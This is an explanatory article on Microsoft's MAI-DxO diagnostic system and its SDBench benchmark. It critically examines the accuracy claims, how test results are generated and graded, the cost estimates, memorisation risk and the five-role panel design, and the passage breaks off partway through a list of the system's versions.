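# Microsoft's MAI-DxO diagnostic system and the claim of a path to medical superintelligence

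## What MAI-DxO is and what Microsoft has claimed for it

The Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) is an experimental computer system that works through a written medical case in steps, requesting facts about the patient, ordering tests and finally naming a diagnosis. Microsoft has published two sets of results for it. In June 2025, Nori, Daswani and colleagues reported in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 85.5% of 304 difficult cases, while a group of practising doctors averaged 20%. That paper was a preprint, posted online before independent reviewers had checked it. The journal *Science* published a revised, peer-reviewed version on 22 October 2026. Its abstract, as reproduced in the news report *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), gives 83.2% for MAI-DxO on cases of this kind and 36.1%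 for doctors.

Neither comparison involved patients. The system and the doctors each started with a summary of a few sentences. They typed requests for more information to a second AI program that had the full case file, then gave one final diagnosis, which a third program marked against the published answer. The doctors were generalists (primary care doctors and hospital internists). In the preprint, they worked from memory and attempted only the 56 most recent of the 304 cases. In the *Science* paper, the 36.1% score came from doctors who could consult reference material. Doctors without reference material scored 22%.

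Press reports give different accuracy ratios because they compare the system with different groups of doctors. "Up to four times" holds only against the doctors who worked from memory (83 divided by 22 is about 3.8), as SMARTmania's *AI Microsoftu porazila lékaře, jenže skutečného pacienta ještě neviděla* pointed out. Against the doctors with reference material, the ratio is about 2.3, and KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) accordingly describes the system as "more than twice as accurate". The two papers used different underlying models, and 85.5% was the best of several configurations, so the small drop to 83.2% is not evidence that the system got worse.

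The *Science* paper added 325 cases from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of emergency-department visits at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. MAI-DxO scored 80.3% on these cases, and doctors scored 46.8%.

### The terms

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how text continues. With further training it can answer questions and follow instructions. GPT, Claude and Gemini are families of such models. The text a user or developer gives the model is called the prompt, and its wording can considerably change the quality of the answer.

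MAI-DxO is a set of prompts and control steps, which Microsoft calls an orchestrator, wrapped around a general language model (the base model). It has no medical model of its own, and the base model may come from another company. The preprint's best result used OpenAI's o3, and the *Science* paper used OpenAI's GPT-5. The prompts direct the base model to write a discussion of the case among five doctors. In the preprint's design, one model writes all five parts, though many news reports describe a "team of AI agents." Because the developers only wrote instructions for the base model and didn't change its internal parameters, they can replace it when a better one comes out.

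A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain what a doctor knows about a patient so far, usually in order of likelihood. The doctor shortens and reorders the list as results come in.

The 304 cases come from clinicopathological conferences, where a doctor reasons through a real patient's case before an audience and a pathologist then reveals the answer. The *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) prints these as the Case Records of the Massachusetts General Hospital. The answers range from Covid-19 pneumonia to low blood sugar in a newborn caused by a hormone-producing tumour. The journal selects cases for difficulty and teaching value, so they differ greatly from those a doctor sees on an ordinary day in a clinic. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, called the series "an ultimate crossword for doctors" in *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman* (Kantrowitz,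 2025).

Sequential diagnosis means reaching a diagnosis in steps, where each question or test depends on what the last one showed. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), the Microsoft post that accompanied the preprint, gives the everyday example of a patient with a cough and a fever, whose doctor looks at blood tests and a chest X-ray before settling on pneumonia. One of the NEJM cases opens with far fewer useful clues. A 52-year-old man in a hospital in Argentina has a fever and failing lungs, imaging shows cloudy patches in his lungs, and red cells make up 56.9% of his blood by volume. Whoever is diagnosing him has to ask for everything else, including where he has been and what he has touched.

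### Why the researchers moved away from exam questions

Most earlier tests of medical AI used multiple-choice exam questions. Each question gave the patient's complaint, history, examination findings and test results in one paragraph. The United States Medical Licensing Examination, which doctors must pass to practise there, was among the first sources of such questions. King and Nori wrote that AI systems reached near-perfect scores on it within three years. Once every strong model scores close to the maximum, the test can no longer rank them or measure further improvement.

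Nori and colleagues also objected that whoever writes these questions has already done much of the diagnostic work by choosing which facts to include. They said the format can hide weaknesses such as settling on a diagnosis too early, ordering tests indiscriminately, and holding on to a first guess against later evidence. A model that would send every patient for a brain scan can get the same mark as one that would ask a single well-chosen question, because the format doesn't let either model order tests or ask questions. In a statement quoted in Quartz's *Microsoft says its new AI is way better than doctors at diagnosing*, Suleyman likewise said that "real patients don't come with ABC answer options".

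Harder cases alone would not have fixed this. Other groups had already tested models on the NEJM case records, among them McDuff and colleagues, who worked on a diagnostic system called AMIE. They condensed each case into a single prompt and asked for ten possible diagnoses, so the model received the facts without having to look for them. In 2024, Li and colleagues made models gather information, but they used licensing-exam questions a few sentences long and let the models question only the patient, without ordering tests. The Microsoft group combined the two approaches by using the long, hard cases and releasing facts only on request. It also attached a price to every test.

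The saturation argument is hard to dispute. King and Nori also object that multiple-choice questions favour memorisation, but the concern about memorisation applies to their own benchmark too. The NEJM had published all 304 cases, and although they are behind a paywall, some may have been in the training data of the models tested. Nori and colleagues acknowledged this risk, which is one reason they held back the 56 newest cases as a separate test set.

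### Earlier programs for sequential diagnosis

Computer scientists had worked on step-by-step diagnosis for more than half a century before MAI-DxO. Nori and colleagues traced their system's lineage to Gorry and Barnett's 1968 program for kidney disease, followed by work on pathology by Eric Horvitz, David Heckerman and others in the 1980s and early 1990s, and on trauma care by Horvitz and Seiver in 1997. Horvitz also co-wrote the MAI-DxO preprint.

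The older programs rested on Bayesian probability, a rule for revising a belief when evidence arrives:

P(disease | finding) = P(finding | disease) × P(disease) ÷ P(finding)

The left side is the probability of the disease given the finding. The right side depends mainly on how common the disease is among such patients and how often it produces the finding.

This guides the choice of a test. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a patient has a 30% chance of having pneumonia and a 70% chance of having bronchitis, and that a chest X-ray shows a shadow in 90% of pneumonia patients and 5% of bronchitis patients. A shadow raises the probability of pneumonia from 30% to about 89%, and a clear film lowers it to about 4%. If a blood test is abnormal in 60% of pneumonia patients and 40% of bronchitis patients, an abnormal result raises the probability only to about 39%, and a normal one lowers it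 only to about 22%. The X-ray therefore separates the two diseases far better. The next step, which comes from decision theory, is to weigh how much a test would improve the eventual decision against its cost and its risk to the patient. A program that repeats this calculation after every result is doing sequential diagnosis, and it can also work out when to stop, which is when no remaining test is worth its cost and risk.

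According to Nori and colleagues, programs of this type reached expert level in their specialities. They did not spread widely because it took too much work to establish how often each disease produces each finding. A program that covers 100 diseases and 200 findings needs 20,000 such figures, even under the simplifying assumption that findings occur independently of one another for a given disease. Specialists had to supply or check the figures, and a program for another branch of medicine required a new set.

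A language model removes that bottleneck. It has learned associations between diseases and findings across every speciality from its training text, so nobody has to fill in a table. In the older programs, though, an expert could look up a doubtful probability and correct it. MAI-DxO also prompts its base model for a list of likely diagnoses with probabilities, but the model generates those probabilities as text, with no underlying table to inspect.

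### Who made it

MAI-DxO comes from a health unit that Microsoft started at the end of 2024 within Microsoft AI, its consumer AI division. Fanatik's *Medicii, bătuţi de inteligenţa artificială*, which relays an interview in the *Financial Times*, reports that Suleyman staffed the unit with people from DeepMind, the Google-owned AI laboratory he co-founded. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health work, previously ran DeepMind's health unit. Harsha Nori is the first of the preprint's fifteen authors and shares equal credit with five of the others. King, Horvitz and Suleyman are also authors, and King and Suleyman signed the *Science* paper too.

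The authors include the head of the division and the head of the health unit, the two people who have presented the results to journalists. The same group wrote the test, built the system that scores highest on it and ran the comparison with doctors. Peer review offers some protection, but reviewers normally judge the manuscript without rerunning the experiment. Microsoft also has a commercial interest. King and Nori say its Bing search engine and Copilot assistant handle more than 50 million health-related sessions a day.

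### What Microsoft has claimed

Microsoft's first claim is about the system's accuracy, given in the figures above. King and Nori extended this claim from the benchmark to medicine in general. They argued that no single doctor can cover the whole NEJM series, while AI can combine a generalist's breadth with a specialist's depth.

Nori and colleagues reported that MAI-DxO cut the estimated cost of diagnosis by 20% compared with the doctors and by 70% compared with o3 on its own. These savings came from a configuration that was right in about 80% of cases and cost roughly $2,400 a case, against $2,963 for the doctors. The configuration that reached 85.5% accuracy cost $7,184 a case, more than twice the doctors' figure. King and Nori's summary that MAI-DxO had both higher accuracy and lower costs than physicians makes it easy to miss that the preprint's highest accuracy and its savings over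 doctors come from different configurations. For the *Science* paper, IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* puts test costs at between a third and a half of the doctors', but cautions that these are estimates and that no hospital has yet saved any money.

Microsoft also claims that the method does not depend on one supplier's models. In the preprint, MAI-DxO raised the accuracy of models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta by an average of 11 percentage points.

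Microsoft's most ambitious claim is in the title of King and Nori's post, which presents the work as a step towards "medical superintelligence", roughly a system that outperforms any doctor. Microsoft AI used the phrase again in its announcement *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

### Events from June 2025 to November 2026

- 30 June 2025: Microsoft AI announces MAI-DxO in King and Nori's post and releases the preprint.
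- November 2025: Microsoft forms the MAI Superintelligence Team, with medicine as a focus, as IBTimes UK reported.
- 30 April 2026: *Science* publishes a separate study of AI diagnosis by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess.
- 22 October 2026: *Science* publishes the revised MAI-DxO study, with GPT-5, the emergency cases and doctors who could look things up.
- October 2026: Microsoft announces a study of MAI-DxO with patients at Beth Israel Deaconess.
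- November 2026: that study has yet to produce results.

The results of the April 2026 study are not evidence about MAI-DxO, though the study is easy to confuse with Microsoft's because it appeared in the same journal and involved the same Boston hospital. According to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), it tested a reasoning model from OpenAI, partly on the records of patients the hospital's emergency department had already treated.

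### Whether it is still a prototype

In June 2025 King and Nori described MAI-DxO and its benchmark as "research demonstrations only" and wrote that the work had not been approved for clinical use. heise online's *On the way to medical superintelligence*, citing an unnamed executive in *Wired*, reported that Microsoft had not decided at the time whether to sell the system, and that it might build it into Bing.

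MAI-DxO remains a research prototype after the *Science* paper. SMARTmania reported in October 2026 that Microsoft had run it only on past cases and had given no date or route to market, and that Suleyman said the study needs clinical validation. Microsoft is releasing the benchmark as open source, but only for selected NEJM cases. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) noted that there is also a public description of the emergency cases.

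The Beth Israel Deaconess study would be the first test of the system that doesn't rely on archived files. Patients will use the system directly, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of independent doctors. King told *The Verge* in October 2026 that the study could begin within a couple of months. *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) reports that Suleyman expects major deployments in 2027, which leaves little time to run the study and report its results first.

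## How a published case record was turned into an interactive test

Every published score for MAI-DxO comes from the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark (SDBench), a benchmark that the Microsoft team built itself. A program called the Gatekeeper holds the case file, and another called the Judge marks the final diagnosis. A separate program adds up the price of the medical tests.

### One case from opening to score

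Nori and colleagues printed one complete MAI-DxO run in the appendix to their preprint. They ran it on 26 June 2025, the day the NEJM published the case. The case opens with a 63-year-old woman who has shortness of breath and swelling, along with thickened soft tissue at the back of her abdomen, in the centre of her chest and around her heart and blood vessels.

After an opening like this, SDBench allows three actions: asking a free-text question about the patient's history or examination, ordering a specific test, and giving a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

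MAI-DxO began with three rounds of five questions. The Gatekeeper's replies described two months of worsening breathlessness, a dry cough, thirst and heavy urination. They also listed the woman's medicines, including desmopressin, a drug that reduces urine output. When MAI-DxO asked why she was taking it, the Gatekeeper replied that specialists had confirmed central diabetes insipidus, a hormone deficiency that makes the kidneys pass too much water. Asked about earlier scans, the Gatekeeper gave the findings of two CT scans and an MRI.

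MAI-DxO then listed three candidates. The first was IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that makes organs swell and scar. The others were Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare condition in which white blood cells called histiocytes build up in the tissues, and lymphoma. MAI-DxO ordered a test for the IgG4 antibody and routine blood tests. The antibody level was normal, so MAI-DxO moved Erdheim-Chester disease to the top of the list and ordered a needle biopsy, X-rays of the legs and a test for a mutation in the BRAF gene. The biopsy showed histiocytes with the expected markers, the leg bones were unusually dense in a pattern typical of the disease, and the mutation was present. MAI-DxO answered "Erdheim-Chester disease", which was the published diagnosis.

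The printed transcript labels each reply "real" if it came from the case file and "synthetic" if the Gatekeeper made it up. Players do not see these labels. Of the 21 replies, 12 were synthetic, including the antibody level, the biopsy and the leg X-rays. The BRAF result was real.

The opening also mentioned thickened tissue deep in the body, which a doctor would normally need a scan to find. SDBench openings are abstracts of finished cases, so whoever writes one knows the answer and chooses the facts with it in mind. Some give much less help than this one. Another in the preprint describes a 29-year-old woman who has a sore throat, with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and has not improved on antimicrobial drugs. Nori and colleagues criticised exam questions for being written this way, though in SDBench the problem is limited to the two or three sentences of the opening.

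### Where the cases came from

The 304 NEJM cases are consecutive and date from 2017 to 2025, so the team could not pick out the ones its system handled well. The journal still chose which cases to publish, and none of the patients turns out to be healthy.

The team developed the system on the 248 older cases and set aside the 56 most recent, from 2024 and 2025, as a hidden test set. They never retrained a model, but they could still have adjusted the prompts until they suited only those 248 cases, which is called overfitting. To guard against this, they did not run any version of the system on the 56 cases until its design was final.

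A hidden set of cases can serve as an unseen test only once. By the time of the *Science* paper, the team had already published its system's results on these cases, so they could no longer provide such a test for later changes to the design.

The emergency cases had a new split between development and testing. Their source database covers about 425,000 emergency-department stays between 2011 and 2019, as Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues report in *MIMIC-IV-ED* (2023). It includes vital signs, medication records and the information staff collect on arrival to decide who needs care first.

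According to Libnanews's summary of the public description, the Microsoft dataset contains 488 records of patients admitted to the hospital after an emergency visit. The team used 163 for development and 325 for the published scores. It chose cases with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, and left out patients who went straight to intensive care. The dataset therefore excludes people treated in the emergency department and sent home, as well as many of the most severely ill.

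The reference diagnoses are also less reliable for the emergency cases than for the NEJM cases. The NEJM publishes cases with a worked-out answer, usually one that a pathologist has confirmed. For an emergency case, the reference is the final diagnosis attached to a hospital record. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the 488 records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13 (18%).

If the unreviewed records contain errors at the same rate, about one reference diagnosis in six is still wrong, and a system that always named the patient's real condition would score about 85%. The true error rate could be lower, because the reviewers may have started with records that looked doubtful, and some corrections may have been small. Even so, differences of a few points between systems scoring near 85% mean little until clinicians have checked the remaining records.

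### What the Gatekeeper releases

In the preprint, the Gatekeeper is o4-mini, a small OpenAI model that works from the full case file, including the final diagnosis. Doctors devised its rules. It should release only what a clinician could properly learn from the particular question or test, without interpreting results or offering hints. It should withhold scans until someone orders them, and any finding that proves a disease on its own until someone requests the exact test that shows it. It politely refuses vague requests such as "blood work" but accepts "CBC" (a complete blood count).

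The printed run shows a gap in these rules. MAI-DxO never ordered a scan of the woman's chest or abdomen. It asked whether she had had any, and the Gatekeeper returned the findings. Doctors can also look at a patient's earlier scans, but a published case record covers the whole investigation, so a question about past scans can return findings from ones that the patient's own doctors ordered on their way to the diagnosis.

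At first, the Gatekeeper answered "Not Available" when the case file did not contain a result. In pilot runs, doctors and models often requested such results, and the team found that this answer gave information away. A case file mostly contains what the patient's doctors chose to check, so someone who orders a liver biopsy and gets this answer can guess that the liver is not the problem. The answer also discouraged reasonable routes to the diagnosis that the original doctors had not taken.

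The team changed the Gatekeeper so that it makes up realistic missing results, consistent with the rest of the case, without indicating that it has done so. According to Libnanews, the program that supplies the information may still make up missing answers in the emergency cases.

Nori and colleagues asked a panel of doctors to check 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, both real and synthetic. The reviewers looked for clues to the diagnosis, results of tests that nobody had ordered, interpretations that went beyond the data, and decisive findings released too early. They flagged eight as possibly inappropriate but, after discussing them as a group, judged that none had leaked the diagnosis.

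Eight in 508 replies is 1.6%, but the doctors who took the test made about 14 requests per case. If each counted reply answers one request and the problems occur independently, about one case in five would contain at least one reply that the panel might have flagged.

The check found no outright leaks in 508 replies, which makes frequent leaks unlikely but doesn't rule out occasional ones. The true rate could be as high as about 0.6% of replies (at the usual 95% confidence level), which would affect up to 8% of cases.

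### Whether the invented results point to the answer

A more serious worry is that synthetic replies can hint at the diagnosis while following every rule. The Gatekeeper returns what a test would probably have shown, working from a file that includes the diagnosis. If the patient has Erdheim-Chester disease, the Gatekeeper will probably return leg X-ray findings typical of that disease. The panel had no reason to flag such a reply, because someone had ordered the test and the reply contained only an objective finding.

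Test results should point towards the disease, but real ones sometimes mislead. Suppose again that a chest X-ray shows a shadow in 90% of pneumonia patients. The other 10% have clear films, which may lead a doctor to drop the correct diagnosis. A Gatekeeper that always returns the most likely finding would report a shadow for every pneumonia patient, so nobody taking the interactive test would have to recover from a misleading negative.

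Several replies in the printed run could have had this effect. The normal antibody level that moved MAI-DxO away from its first guess was synthetic, and so was the reply that confirmed diabetes insipidus, a well-known complication of Erdheim-Chester disease. But each label applies to a whole reply, so the Gatekeeper may have taken parts of the synthetic replies from the file. Thirst and heavy urination, the main symptoms of diabetes insipidus, appear in a reply labeled "real".

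The diagnosis in this case rested partly on real evidence. The BRAF result was real and came from a tissue sample, so the woman's doctors had evidently taken some kind of biopsy, and the synthetic biopsy report may have differed little from the real one. The invented findings probably still made the diagnosis easier to reach than it would have been with a real patient.

The doctors in the study used the same Gatekeeper, so they too received results that fitted the true disease. These results therefore distort the comparison between doctors and AI less than they distort either score alone. They can still skew the comparison, because a doctor or AI system that orders more tests missing from the file receives more of these fitted results. One that knows the textbook pattern of a rare disease also gains more from seeing it.

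Removing the diagnosis from the Gatekeeper's file would create a different problem, because the Gatekeeper might then generate normal leg X-rays for a patient with Erdheim-Chester disease and so penalise someone for ordering the right test. Nori and colleagues could instead have run the same cases with and without the diagnosis in the file and compared the scores, or reported accuracy separately for cases in which a synthetic result was decisive, but they did neither. The synthetic results probably raise the scores of both doctors and AI systems by an unknown amount.

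### How the Judge marks an answer

In the preprint, SDBench uses OpenAI's o3 as the Judge to compare each answer with the published diagnosis, because an exact text comparison would miss correct answers that are worded differently. The Judge scores each answer from 1 to 5, using the case file and a marking scheme written by doctors. The scheme covers the disease itself, its cause, its location in the body, and how specific and complete the answer is. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct.

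The table applies the scheme to a case whose published diagnosis is infective endocarditis (an infection of the heart's lining or valves) caused by the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. Nori and colleagues give "bacterial endocarditis" as an example of an acceptable variation on this diagnosis. The other answers illustrate how the scheme would probably apply.

| Score | What the score means | Example answer |
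|---|---|---|
| 5 | The same diagnosis, or a correct and more specific version | Endocarditis due to *Staphylococcus aureus* |
| 4 | The right disease with a minor detail missing or slightly wrong; treatment would stay largely the same | Bacterial endocarditis |
| 3 | The right general category with a major error, or a correct diagnosis plus an unrelated one; further tests or the outlook would change | Fungal endocarditis |
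| 2 | Only a superficial resemblance; further tests would go in the wrong direction | Inflammation of the heart muscle |
| 1 | No meaningful overlap; acting on the answer would probably harm the patient | Kidney stones |

An answer needs at least a 4 to count as correct, and whether it gets a 3 or a 4 depends on how the examiner interprets "largely the same" treatment. Doctors treat *Staphylococcus aureus* with different antibiotics from some other bacteria that infect heart valves, so a strict examiner might want the bacterium named. A more lenient one would accept "bacterial endocarditis", because any doctor who suspects it will send blood to the laboratory to identify the bacterium anyway.

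Nori and colleagues tested the Judge against Microsoft's in-house doctors, who independently marked 56 answers from the most accurate version of MAI-DxO and 56 from human participants, one for each case in the hidden set. They measured agreement on whether each answer was correct with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

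A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa was 0.70 for the MAI-DxO answers and 0.87 for the human ones.

The lower figure for MAI-DxO reflects how often the Judge and the doctors would agree by chance when both accept nearly every answer, not many mistakes by the Judge. They disagreed on only five of all 112 answers. Suppose three of those answers were MAI-DxO's, with the Judge accepting 49 of its 56 answers and the doctors accepting 52. The two would then agree on 53 answers, or 94.6%. Two examiners who accepted answers at random at those rates would agree 82.1% of the time, so kappa would be (94.6 − 82.1) ÷ (100 − 82.1), or 0.70. Most of the human answers were wrong, but they were more evenly split between right and wrong, so chance agreement was lower and a similar number of disagreements reduced kappa less.

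In four of the five disagreements, the doctors thought the Judge had been too strict. This suggests that its errors, if they had any effect, made the published accuracy slightly too low. With 56 cases, changing the mark on one case moves a score by 1.8 percentage points.

The check has limits. The doctors worked for the company whose system they were marking. They marked only a sample of human answers and the answers from one version of MAI-DxO, so the kappas do not cover the other AI models. The figures apply to o3 with this marking scheme and would not carry over to a newer model marking the answers.

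### Three OpenAI models in one test

The Gatekeeper, the Judge and the base model used for the preprint's best result were all OpenAI models. For that result, o3 graded answers that o3 had produced. The *Science* paper's main result also used an OpenAI base model, GPT-5.

A language model that marks other models' work may favour answers that resemble its own. SDBench limits this risk because each answer is the name of a disease, not an essay whose style could affect the mark. The doctors' check also showed no sign that the Judge was lenient towards MAI-DxO. But the doctors marked no answers from systems running on Google's or Anthropic's models, so their check could not show whether the Judge marked those systems more harshly than ones running on OpenAI's models.

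Bias towards OpenAI's models is harder to rule out in the Gatekeeper. These models have probably learned from much of the same text and may represent a typical case of a disease in similar ways. When o4-mini makes up a biopsy report, it may write the version that o3 recognises most easily. Models from other developers have learned from much of the same medical literature, so their disadvantage may be small, but it could matter in a ranking where models are a few points apart. This bias is unlikely to explain the much larger gap between the best systems and the doctors.

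Rerunning the test with a Gatekeeper and a Judge from another developer would answer the question. Outside researchers may soon be able to try this, since 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports that Microsoft will give them the benchmark's evaluation code and its method for estimating costs.

### How the benchmark prices a diagnosis

If SDBench measured only accuracy, the best strategy would be to order every test. Nori and colleagues added prices to discourage this. The prices are also a rough proxy for other drawbacks of testing, such as discomfort and delay.

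Each visit costs a fixed $300, which covers questions and physical examination. A visit can include any number of consecutive questions and ends when the player orders a test. A language model translates each order into one or more Current Procedural Terminology codes, which American doctors use for billing. The program then looks up the codes in a 2023 price list that a large US health system published under federal transparency rules. It found a matching code for more than 98% of the tests, and a language model estimated the price of the rest.

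In the preprint, running the model accounts for about $0.15 of these per-case figures, and the rest is what the visits and tests would have cost a real patient or insurer. Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* mistakenly describes the thousands of dollars per case as the cost of running the AI.

The visit rule can distort the cost totals. In the Erdheim-Chester case, the three rounds of questions count as one visit, so MAI-DxO obtained the findings of two CT scans and an MRI for a single $300 visit fee. Someone who asks a question, orders a test and then asks another question pays for two visits.

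The doctors could make only one request at a time, and they averaged 6.6 questions and 7.2 tests per case. If they had alternated between questions and tests throughout, visits would have accounted for almost $2,000 of their average bill of $2,963. MAI-DxO could ask up to five questions or order up to three tests at once. Because this could be an unfair advantage, Nori and colleagues also ran MAI-DxO on the hidden cases with one request at a time. Its accuracy did not change, and its average cost fell from $5,084 to $3,991. So making one request at a time does not necessarily raise the bill, perhaps because each result can make the next test unnecessary.

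SDBench's estimate includes only the listed price of each test. A needle biopsy beside the kidney can cause bleeding, and a patient may wait days for the result, but the estimate includes neither the risk nor the delay. It also leaves out discomfort, travel, the time doctors spend writing reports, equipment maintenance, whether the local hospital offers the test, and whether an insurer will approve it. Prices vary between regions, hospitals and insurers, and Libnanews notes that the newer study still uses standard US prices.

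Nori and colleagues accept most of these limits. They describe the costs as first approximations and argue that comparisons remain useful because the same method applies to everyone. This argument works well for errors that affect all players alike, such as a price list that is 20% too high throughout, but less well when players prefer different tests. If one orders a biopsy and another a scan with the same listed price, SDBench treats them as equal, although the biopsy carries more risk. The estimates can show that one player ordered far more testing than another but not, when the totals are close, whose tests would have been easier on the patient.

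### Whether the models had seen the cases before

A model trained on a case might recall the diagnosis from the opening alone. Some openings are distinctive enough for this, such as the one about the man in Argentina with failing lungs. The model's questions and tests would then not affect the result.

The 56 hidden cases offer the best evidence against the idea that memory produced the high scores. The journal published most of them after the cut-off dates for the training text of the models in the preprint. If the models had relied on memory, accuracy should have fallen on these cases. Instead, it stayed at a comparable level, and the AI systems tended to do slightly better on them than on the full set.

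This makes it unlikely that memorisation explains most of the preprint's result, but it does not rule out a smaller contribution. In one caption, Nori and colleagues describe the newer cases as "provably outside the training corpora", but in the main text they claim this only for the majority. With only 56 new cases and 248 older ones, chance alone could produce a difference of around 10 percentage points for a system that is right about 85% of the time. The newer cases may also have been easier, which would hide a loss of accuracy. Nori and colleagues could have tightened the test by scoring each model only on cases published after its own training cut-off date.

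No existing model could have trained on the article about the 63-year-old woman's case, because it came out on the morning of the run. But this is only one case, and the team chose to publish the run.

The argument from dates is weaker for newer models. All 304 cases had appeared by the middle of 2025, but Microsoft also tested MAI-DxO with GPT-5.5, which, as Punto Informatico notes, came out in April 2026. The training data of a model released that late may include text from after the last case appeared. It could also include the preprint, which contains the Erdheim-Chester case from the opening to the answer. Such a model's strong results on the 56 cases are evidence against memorisation only if its training data ended before those cases appeared.

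The emergency cases are less likely to have appeared in the models' training data. Researchers who want the original database must register, prove their identity, complete training and sign a data use agreement, according to the page for *MIMIC-IV-ED Demo* (2023), an open sample of 100 patients. Web scraping would therefore not normally collect the full records. The records also lack the long published discussion that explains the answer to an NEJM case. Good scores on them make memorisation a less likely explanation for the system's overall performance. They cannot show how much memorisation contributed to the NEJM scores, because the two sets also differ in difficulty and in the quality of their reference diagnoses.

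## How the system chooses questions, tests and a diagnosis

In SDBench, the player decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to stop. MAI-DxO makes these decisions through a written discussion among five imaginary doctors. At each turn, the base model has the opening of the case, everything the Gatekeeper has returned so far, and instructions to work through the doctors' parts and finish with one action.

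### One round of the panel

Nori and colleagues designed the panel with input from physicians and gave each role one part of the diagnostic work.

| Role | What it works from | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Dr. Hypothesis | The latest findings and the previous list of diagnoses | The three likeliest diagnoses, ranked by probability |
| Dr. Test-Chooser | The leading diagnoses | Up to three tests that would best tell them apart |
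| Dr. Challenger | The leading diagnosis and the evidence so far | Contradictory findings, warnings about clinging to a first guess, and tests that could prove the leading diagnosis wrong |
| Dr. Stewardship | The proposed tests | Cheaper equivalents, and a veto on expensive tests that would reveal little |
| Dr. Checklist | The draft order and the discussion behind it | A silent check that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent |

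The case of the 63-year-old woman with Erdheim-Chester disease shows how the roles work together. While IgG4-related disease was the leading diagnosis, the model named the IgG4 antibody test as the decisive one, because it was inexpensive and a high level would strongly support that diagnosis. As Dr. Test-Chooser, the model added routine blood tests that needed no second blood draw. As Dr. Challenger, it noted that bone involvement would favour Erdheim-Chester disease, but it kept the antibody test first as the quicker and cheaper option. As Dr. Stewardship, it approved the order after finding no duplicates and no more than three tests.

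After the normal antibody result, the system, as Dr. Test-Chooser, proposed leg X-rays to look for the bone changes it had raised a turn earlier as Dr. Challenger. As Dr. Stewardship, it approved the biopsy, an expensive and invasive test, under a "tissue-proof rule". This is apparently an instruction to obtain a tissue sample before naming certain diseases, but Nori and colleagues do not describe the rule anywhere else.

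The printed discussion has only a few terse lines for each of the two test orders and none for the three turns of questions. The ranked lists contain no probabilities, although Dr. Hypothesis's job is to keep the probabilities up to date.

### When the panel stops

Each discussion, which Nori and colleagues call a "Chain of Debate", ends in a consensus to ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis. They do not describe a vote or any other way of settling disagreements. Since one model writes every part, the consensus is the action it writes at the end.

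The panel may give a diagnosis only if its certainty exceeds a threshold. Nori and colleagues do not publish the threshold or explain how the model expresses its certainty. A lower threshold would end cases sooner and more cheaply, but with more mistakes. The rule also works well only if the model's certainty is calibrated, meaning that diagnoses assigned 90% certainty are right about 90% of the time. The preprint includes no measurement of calibration.

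After the first diagnosis, the system runs a second check, using a fixed message to ask the model whether it is quite sure and tell it to consider other diagnoses, further questions and tests that could confirm or rule out its answer. Under these instructions, the model should choose cheap and less invasive tests where possible and must not make repeat requests. The model can then resume the investigation or give its diagnosis again. In the Erdheim-Chester case, it repeated the diagnosis without ordering anything more.

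This check can catch a diagnosis that the model reached too early, by letting it gather more evidence. It is less useful when the model has never learned to recognise the disease, since the same model does the checking. Nori and colleagues do not report how often the message changed an answer or made a correct one wrong.

### One model plays every part

Some news reports described MAI-DxO as a debate among rival companies' models. OR Manager (2025), relaying an article in *Wired*, reported that the system made GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama and Grok work together. Shryock (2025), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms physicians on complex diagnostic challenges*, wrote that the tool integrates multiple language models.

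In the 2025 preprint, a single language model plays all five doctors. The team tested models from several companies, each running a full panel by itself. In the budgeted version, a separate call to a language model tracks spending but takes no part in the debate.

Microsoft's own wording may have caused the confusion between roles and separate models. In the paragraph that introduced MAI-DxO, King and Nori wrote that "orchestrating multiple language models" would be critical for complex clinical work. Their diagram's caption said more clearly that the system turns any language model into a virtual panel. Mediafax's *Instrumentul AI de la Microsoft pune diagnostice de patru ori mai precis*, relaying the *Financial Times*, described five AI agents with distinct roles, which is accurate if "agent" means a role and not a separate model.

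Coverage of the *Science* paper suggests the same arrangement. SMARTmania reports that several agents challenge one another over several rounds and that GPT-5 powers them all. UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* lists base models from five companies, but it gives scores for individual models with and without the panel, which implies that the team again tried them one at a time. According to KultureGeek's *MAI-DxO*, Microsoft kept this method when it switched to GPT-5.5.

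The newer version may still differ by calling GPT-5 separately for each role, since 박 describes several AI doctors who each propose a diagnosis before they debate. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, mentions only a simulated panel of clinical experts, which would fit a design with or without separate calls.

The number of models matters because a panel gains most when its members make different mistakes. If five doctors are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority of them will be right about 84% of the time, compared with only 70% if they always make the same mistakes. Five roles played by one model are much closer to the second case. The Dr. Challenger role can prompt the model to use knowledge it would otherwise overlook, but it cannot add knowledge the model lacks. Models from different companies would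 probably fall in between, because they have learned from much of the same text.

### The five versions

Nori and colleagues developed MAI-DxO mainly with GPT-4.1. They then switched features on or off to create five versions, which spend progressively more on the patient:

- Instant answer: the panel names a diagnosis from the opening alone.
- Questions only: the panel can question the patient but cannot order tests, so every case costs one $300 visit.
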